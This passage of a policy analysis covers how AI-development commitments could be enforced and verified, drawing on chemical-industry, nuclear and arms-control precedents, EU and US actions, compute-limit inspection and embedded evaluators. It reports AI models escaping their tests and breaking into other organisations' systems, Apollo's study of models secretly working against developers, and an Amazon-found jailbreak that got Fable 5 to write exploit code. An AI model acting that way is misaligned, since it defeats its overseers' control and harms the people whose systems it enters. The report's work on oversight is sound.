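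Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so for that reason.

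In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked without penalties. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. These facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same part of the industry. They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

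Responsible Care members improved no faster than comparable companies, and in the main analyses they improved more slowly. They had also been dirtier at the start. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test is weak because it can only detect an effect among the few companies that joined or left after 1990. There is no sign that Responsible Care made its members better, though the evidence doesn't establish that it made them worse.

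Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a report on the members alone could have made the programme look very successful. A likely explanation for the result, according to King and Lenox, is that without penalties a company could join to protect its reputation and leave the hard work to others. They also mention a more innocent possibility, that members reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did and so looked dirtier at the start.

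They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body that other research had credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government's nuclear regulator a critical assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator shut the plant down. Nuclear companies therefore knew that if they ignored their peers, the regulator could step in and close them. They were also few and competed less fiercely than AI developers do, so their success may not carry over to AI.

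The chemical industry later became stricter. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle (2002) that Responsible Care had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Reviewing other schemes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. This supports a role for governments in enforcement, but that role may be only to intervene when an industry scheme fails.

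### Governments as enforcers

The EU has the clearest powers over AI companies. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since 2 August 2025, such as keeping technical documentation, but the European Commission could not fine them until a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties were therefore barely enforceable for the first year. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

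The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had already explained the incidents voluntarily, but the AI Office found their account inadequate, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

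By mid-October the AI Office had not announced a finding or penalty, and it may have trouble reaching either. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies could challenge that reading in court.

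The size of the fine may be a bigger problem. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined at most €600 million. If it expects to earn many times that by reaching some capability first, it can treat the fine as a cost of racing, as in the fourth row of the table above. Excluding the company from the European market would hurt it much more, but would also deprive European customers of the model, so the Commission might hesitate to do so.

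The United States has been less consistent. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The voluntary commitments of 2023 were meant to lead to government action of this kind. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them when the order was revoked, so they formally remained in place, though they were unenforceable.

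A second attempt became weaker before it started. A draft order in spring 2026 would have required 90 days of testing before a release. The version Trump signed in June asks companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days in advance, according to The Next Web. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he feared the text would "get in the way" of the US lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Governments want an early lead too, so they may decide not to punish their own companies.

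The US government can penalize AI developers. Its export-control order in June made Anthropic disable two models within hours. But the order didn't punish a broken promise, and Anthropic could not have avoided it by following any published rule. Penalties encourage developers to keep their promises only if they expect to be penalized when they break them and not when they keep them.

The most recent official agreement has no penalties. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according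 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates let outsiders see whether a company has missed a deadline. The accord may also gain some legal force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns companies that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for those that didn't sign. A person harmed by an unaudited model might then find it easier to argue that its developer was negligent.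 The accord's text also allows that the steps might later become law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Until that happens, an official promise of this kind is hardly more enforceable than the Seoul commitments, even with a president's signature.

### When states leave agreements

States often keep arms control agreements for decades, but they can usually leave them lawfully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. A day later Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads that had never come into force.

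From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and it then restrained neither side. In a repeated game, the punishment for breaking a promise is that both sides return to racing, which in this case took five years from the first public accusation.

Even much harsher outside pressure can fail to restore compliance. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council has imposed heavy sanctions since, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. They reasoned, much as Anthropic did in February 2026, that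 restraint had become too dangerous while a rival was unrestrained.

These cases are a biased sample, since a treaty that nobody leaves doesn't make news. About 190 states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 2025, and only North Korea had announced its withdrawal. Formal treaties also have an advantage over company policies, which can change overnight. If a state gives six months' notice that it is leaving, its partner can prepare to end its own restraint at the same time. The state that leaves can then expect a gain closer to what it would get if both sides raced than to the larger gain from cheating alone. The unwritten US-China understanding of November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions lacks this protection.

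### Why AI company employees asked for government help

In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy saved on 28 July listed 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) described the tools as something to have ready if one ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

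The signatories' main reason was "intense competitive pressure", which they said prevented any one developer from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. On that reading, the signatories want someone to change the incentives so that their employers can do what many of their staff think is right. A government can do this for the developers under its control. The statement asks for an international effort, presumably because the signatories recognise that an American fine wouldn't restrain a Chinese developer.

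Under an international agreement, each government would punish its own companies, but no one could fine either government. Domestic penalties would stop a single company from wrecking the agreement against its government's wishes, but they wouldn't help if the government itself decided to race. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

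Critics of the statement can reply that the companies could act first. Several useful steps would barely set them back in the race, such as publishing the frameworks promised in Seoul, writing commitments precise enough to test, and paying for outside reviews. OpenAI helped shape a statement that asks for government tools, and it could have added a promise of its own. Each company could also announce the conditions under which it would slow down if others did. Antitrust law makes a joint pause risky, but it doesn't prevent a company from deciding on its own to pause.

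The game gives some support to the critics' view, even for steps that involve an initial loss. A developer that restrains itself for one round while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. If the rival then follows, both get 3 in every later round instead of 1. For a developer that values each round at 0.6 times the one before, those later gains are worth 3 today, so the attempt is worthwhile if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of following. If the rival doesn't follow, the developer can go back to racing and loses only the 1 it gave up in the first round.

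The calculation fails if a company can lose the race for good in one round, as many in the industry fear. It also becomes less favourable with more rivals, because the first mover needs all the important ones to follow. The critics are right that competition doesn't excuse the companies for not taking the easy steps, and the signatories have a good case that a long pause needs more than one company's example.

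## Who can check whether a promise is kept

A fine deters a developer only if the developer expects someone to notice the breach, so enforcement depends on verification. Verification differs from monitoring, which collects information whether or not anyone has made a promise. A satellite company that photographs large data centres is monitoring them, but its pictures help verify an agreement only once there is one to compare them with. Parties rely on trust where they lack evidence, as Google would if it accepted OpenAI's word that OpenAI had used a shared jailbreak only for safety work.

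Some cooperation needs little verification. A developer that receives a new testing method can try it and see whether it works. A limit on development is much harder to verify, because each side has to confirm that prohibited development isn't happening anywhere in the other country. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They thought nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. For AI-enabled weapons they expected only limited verification even then, which suggests that the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November on military decisions would be hard to verify.

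### Checking a limit on training

Most proposals for verifying a limit on AI development start with computing power, or compute. Chips are physical objects that someone can count, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. The compute that goes into training a model is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use (utilisation) and the time in seconds. Take 29,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

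29,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^26 operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found four proposed international agreements with an outright ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep every training run below 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They could check compliance in five steps.

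Each government would begin by declaring its data centres and the chips in them. It would need companies' cooperation because they know what they own, but only a state can punish them for a false answer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have so far all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Even an incomplete declaration is useful, because an undeclared data centre found later is a breach in itself, whatever its chips were doing.

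The other side would then compare the declaration with records of chip sales and electricity use. Sales records are promising because so few companies make the parts. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Even without official powers, the research organisation Epoch AI has attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than thirty runs like the one above. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15% of the total.

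Electricity use and cooling equipment help to locate data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Researcher Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The example run would draw about 29 megawatts at a single site, but only about 5 at each site if split across six. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such distributed training a serious problem, so they would rather track chips than search for buildings.

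Anyone can buy satellite pictures, but getting customs files and electricity bills requires state power or the cooperation of suppliers and utilities. This step fails when sites are small or well hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the example. Their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

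Inspectors would next visit the declared sites to count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if inspectors have physical access. The visits require consent from both the company, which controls the building, and the government, which decides whether foreign inspectors may enter the country.

Suppose one of 20 declared sites is hiding a forbidden run and inspectors visit five at random, giving them a 25% chance of picking the right one. If they draw a new random five each time and the run stays where it is, their chance of finding it in four rounds is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. All four rounds must fit into the 100 days that the run lasts. Inspectors could cover all 20 sites in four rounds by skipping sites they had already cleared, but the developer could then move the run to a cleared site. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise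 the run when they see it. If they do so only half the time, their chance of finding it in four rounds falls to about 41%.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will never find a training run at an undeclared one. Arms control treaties deal with this through challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a place it suspects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention and two US-Soviet missile treaties combined these inspections with satellites and other remote sensing. Inspectors still need some reason to suspect a particular building.

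Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so the fourth step is to examine the jobs they run. In one version, equipment in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment for each job. This is a short string that matches only the original code and data, so the operator can't substitute an innocent job later. The inspectors choose a sample of jobs, and the operator sends the original code and data to a secure data centre that both countries have checked. Computers there rerun the jobs and report whether the results match and whether the rules allowed the work, without showing either country the other's secrets.

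The inspectors can then add up the time. The chips in the example supply about 70 million chip-hours in 100 days. If verified work for customers accounts for 80% of that, the remaining time is enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation. This would show that the operator kept to the limit of 10^26 at that site, but it would need to explain more of its time to show that it kept to a limit of 10^25.

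This step depends most on the company, because only the company has the code and data. A state can compel a company to cooperate, but a state that wants to cheat will tell its companies not to. The step also fails if the operator can disguise the work. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

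Employees might reveal a breach that every other method misses, such as a secret site. Whistleblower programmes need companies not to retaliate and states to protect employees if companies do. If the state is breaking the agreement, employees need protection from their own government, and Scher and colleagues suggest a supplementary agreement that would recognise them as victims of persecution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes these programmes as simple and ready to use, but says their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small secret project with carefully chosen staff may never produce a whistleblower.

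### What works now

The main studies agree that people can start work before the new technology is ready. They differ more on how long the technology would take.

| Method | Readiness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, given access | None beyond the political agreement |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results | Little preparation |
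| Devices added to data centres, such as network taps | Need research and hostile testing | Several months to about two years for a first version |
| New meters built into AI chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years for wide use |
| Reliable checks on most data-centre computation | Not available | A few years of serious effort |

Harack and colleagues estimated that added devices would take several months. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. New meters inside chips take longer because manufacturers must redesign the chips and customers must replace the old ones. Some current chips can already run agreed code on data that neither party sees, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection would hold against a well-resourced government.

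Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about checking compliance because a cheat would have to defeat six largely independent methods at once: features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. But they say opponents could probably get round the first three, which are technical, until research makes substantial progress. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for treaties were also the least mature. Chip production may also spread to more companies and countries, so the industry may be harder to track by the time these mechanisms are ready.

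These are expert guesses about equipment that mostly doesn't exist, and they assume a large effort that hadn't begun by autumn 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. One 2026 paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposes recording the traffic of a whole AI cluster without any processor that both sides have to trust. Other tools would still have to determine from the recordings whether the cluster's work was allowed.

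IFP wants the US testing body CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium. The consortium would build prototypes, pay hostile teams to break them, and then build a fully verifiable data centre. IFP accepts that philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but it thinks the government is probably crucial to getting rival companies to collaborate, choosing what an international agreement would need to verify, and giving others confidence in the result. The engineers and hardware would come largely from industry.

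### Secrets, intelligence and better algorithms

A foreign inspector in a data centre might learn how to copy a valuable model or find out what an army is using it for. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political problem for some agreements. They suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, allowing a delay between the work and the check, and using automated tests that reveal only whether an operator complied. Harack (2026) has since argued in *AI Verification* that such tools could spare states and companies from exposing their secrets. The objection about secrecy is strong for now because the tools aren't ready. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or have to shut data centres down.

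Baker and colleagues also worry about too much verification. A body that can see what every large cluster is doing, and perhaps switch it off, would have great power over the industry. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites without the other country's permission, but they often can't show what they find. An agency that releases an intercepted message to prove a breach also reveals which conversation it was listening to. If it withholds the message, others have to take its word, as they did when Washington accused Moscow of testing a banned missile and Moscow denied it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. Each could then decide for itself whether to stay in the agreement, but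 it might not persuade a third country that the other had cheated.

Countries can share some intelligence with an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear technology to military use, has received satellite images and documents from its members, including some about Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. An AI agency could use tips similarly, asking to inspect the suspected site and gathering evidence it can show to everyone.

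Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute, because developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. IFP estimates that training efficiency improves perhaps tenfold a year or more. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in two years, and 290 of the chips in the example could perform those in 100 days while drawing about 0.3 megawatts. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same reduction in operations would take a little over four years.

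Governments could lower the compute limit each year, but they would then have many more sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Tracking new chips from the factory is more reliable as the limit falls, because it works regardless of the size of the building that houses them, but it can't find chips hidden before the agreement began. A compute limit is therefore more useful as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent barrier, whoever enforces it.

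### American seismologists at a Soviet test site

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private US environmental group, tested the claim, sometimes made by advocates of official channels, that only states can verify an arms agreement. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons the year before and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that it couldn't adequately verify a ban. That May, the council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake sensors near each country's main test site.

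By July, American scientists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Underground explosions and earthquakes send different patterns of waves through the ground, so a nearby station can help tell a small test from an earthquake. The team had no Soviet nuclear explosion to record during the pause, but it could measure the background noise and how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves. These two factors determine how small an explosion a station can detect.

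The project showed that private scientists could obtain useful evidence where their government had no monitoring stations. But Moscow had to admit the scientists and their equipment and let the data out, and the Academy was itself a state institution. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. Soviet scientists likewise needed US visas to work near the American test site in Nevada.

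The two governments went further with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive and calculated the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. No private group could have got that close without the cooperation of the state that owned the bomb. The experiment helped the governments agree on verification rules for their 1974 treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons and came into force in 1990.

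The private project's contribution to the official one is hard to judge. The project made foreign instruments on Soviet soil a more familiar idea, but Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for accepting inspections, which he did in a 1987 missile treaty. Still, the two projects show that private scientists can test a method before governments are ready to adopt it. American and Chinese researchers could similarly test a network tap on a small cluster in each country, if both governments let them.

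State bodies aren't guaranteed access either. When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal right to demand access.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

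AI companies have started their own verification experiment. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow how a company trains and uses a model, whereas most outside testers see only a version that is nearly ready for release.

A reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticise it in public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial earlier in the year in which the nonprofit assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," partly because it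 found that a survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, was less reassuring. Faculty is an AI business owned by Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay for the work. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

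The companies and evaluators then argued over who could publish what. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over the evaluators' findings on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. The companies have a real interest in secrecy, but an evaluator may need the information they most want to protect in order to judge a model's risk.

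On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

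So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, while those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, which can't choose or dismiss its examiners, Anthropic selected METR and has no legal obligation to let it stay.

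OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that access to selected material falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

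Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators will learn less if current employees believe the two who were dismissed.

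Private evaluators can check much that governments currently can't, as long as the company keeps cooperating. They are much less useful for verifying an agreement between countries. METR can examine what Anthropic shows it, but it has no power to search for a secret cluster or enter a military laboratory. Beijing would also have little reason to trust an American organisation chosen by an American company.

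A law could solve part of this problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory testing of the most powerful models, either by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The evaluators would have a legal right of entry that a company couldn't withdraw. China would still have to accept their findings, and it might insist on sending its own experts with their own instruments, as the American and Soviet governments did for each other's nuclear tests in 1988.

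## Whether a state can bind all of a country's AI development

Inspectors can hold a developer to an agreement only if the agreement applies to that developer. An agreement's coverage, the share of relevant AI development it applies to, depends on whether one counts developers, computing power or risk. If five of six developers sign a pledge, it covers 83% of developers. If the sixth owns half of the computing power, the pledge covers only the other half, and if the sixth is also the least careful, the pledge may not cover most of the risk.

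The claim that a government can bind every developer on its territory assumes that the government has the legal power to do so and would use that power on everyone, including its own armed forces.

### What company promises leave out

Some companies don't join agreements, and others are founded too late to join. Microsoft trains its own models but isn't one of the six signatories of September's White House accord. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, did say there was "no path forward without regulation", Ya Libnan reported. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence the month after the 2024 Seoul summit, so it couldn't have joined the companies that made promises there.

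Openly released models are harder for a state to bind. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies, and the people who download them have made no commitments. A government can forbid its companies to publish more weights, but US export rules may not allow even that, because they exempt widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

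David Sacks objects that compulsory testing would not work for the "long tail" of small custom models that businesses build for themselves. A law could exempt these models, but some may be dangerous, especially if they are modified versions of powerful downloaded ones. Legislators would have to weigh covering more models against burdening small companies.

Only a government can bring its military into an agreement. A company can try to restrict military use of its own models through contracts, but the military can buy from another supplier or train its own models. Anthropic tried to use its contracts to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected and cut its ties with the company.

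### Six promises or one order

Suppose six developers each promise not to train models beyond some limit, and each keeps its promise with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all six keep it is 0.9^6, or 0.53. Now suppose a government orders all six to respect the limit, and the order holds with probability 0.8. All six comply if the order holds, and none does if it fails, perhaps because a court strikes it down or a new president withdraws it.

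| | Six separate promises | One state order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all six comply | 53% | 80% |
| Average number complying | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Chance that none complies | One in a million | 20% |
| Average number complying if one breach makes all the others race | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The state order is better than the six companies' promises if a single defector can ruin the result. In that case, each company would have to be about 96% reliable for the promises to match the order. Amodei seems to see the problem this way. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

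If each defector adds a similar amount of harm, the promises are better because they produce 0.6 defectors on average, compared with 1.2 under the order. For example, each additional poorly guarded model might lead to somewhat more fraud.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that companies decide independently. If one breach makes the other five race, the promises do worse on both measures, as the last row of the table shows. But if the companies tend to fail for a shared reason, such as a sudden loss of funding, they will more often all keep their promises or all break them. In the extreme case, all six comply with probability 0.9, which is higher than under the order.

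Adding a second country with six developers strengthens the case for governments. The chance that two independent state orders both hold is 0.64, compared with 0.28 that twelve independent company promises all hold. A failed order also needn't free every company. If the six companies' own promises stayed in place as a fallback, the chance of full compliance in one country would rise from 0.80 to about 0.91.

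### The Fable and Mythos order

These probabilities are invented, but the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 gives some idea of how reliable a state order can be. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary early access, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

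Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

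On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restrictions didn't apply to Americans, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

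Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic kept working with officials on wider access. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required government approval of a model.

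The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the flaw, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

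Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's testing body, CAISI, was responsible for such assessments. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials had seen something worse than Anthropic described.

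### How far the order reached

The order showed that the US government can bind a company that disputes its reasons, and other developers took notice. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a similar request to limit GPT-5.6, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew of the "tools at our disposal".

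But the order applied to a single developer. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted to use the disputed technique for an attack could have switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The order also restricted who could use two existing models but didn't stop Anthropic from training their successor, so a limit on development would have to reach much further.

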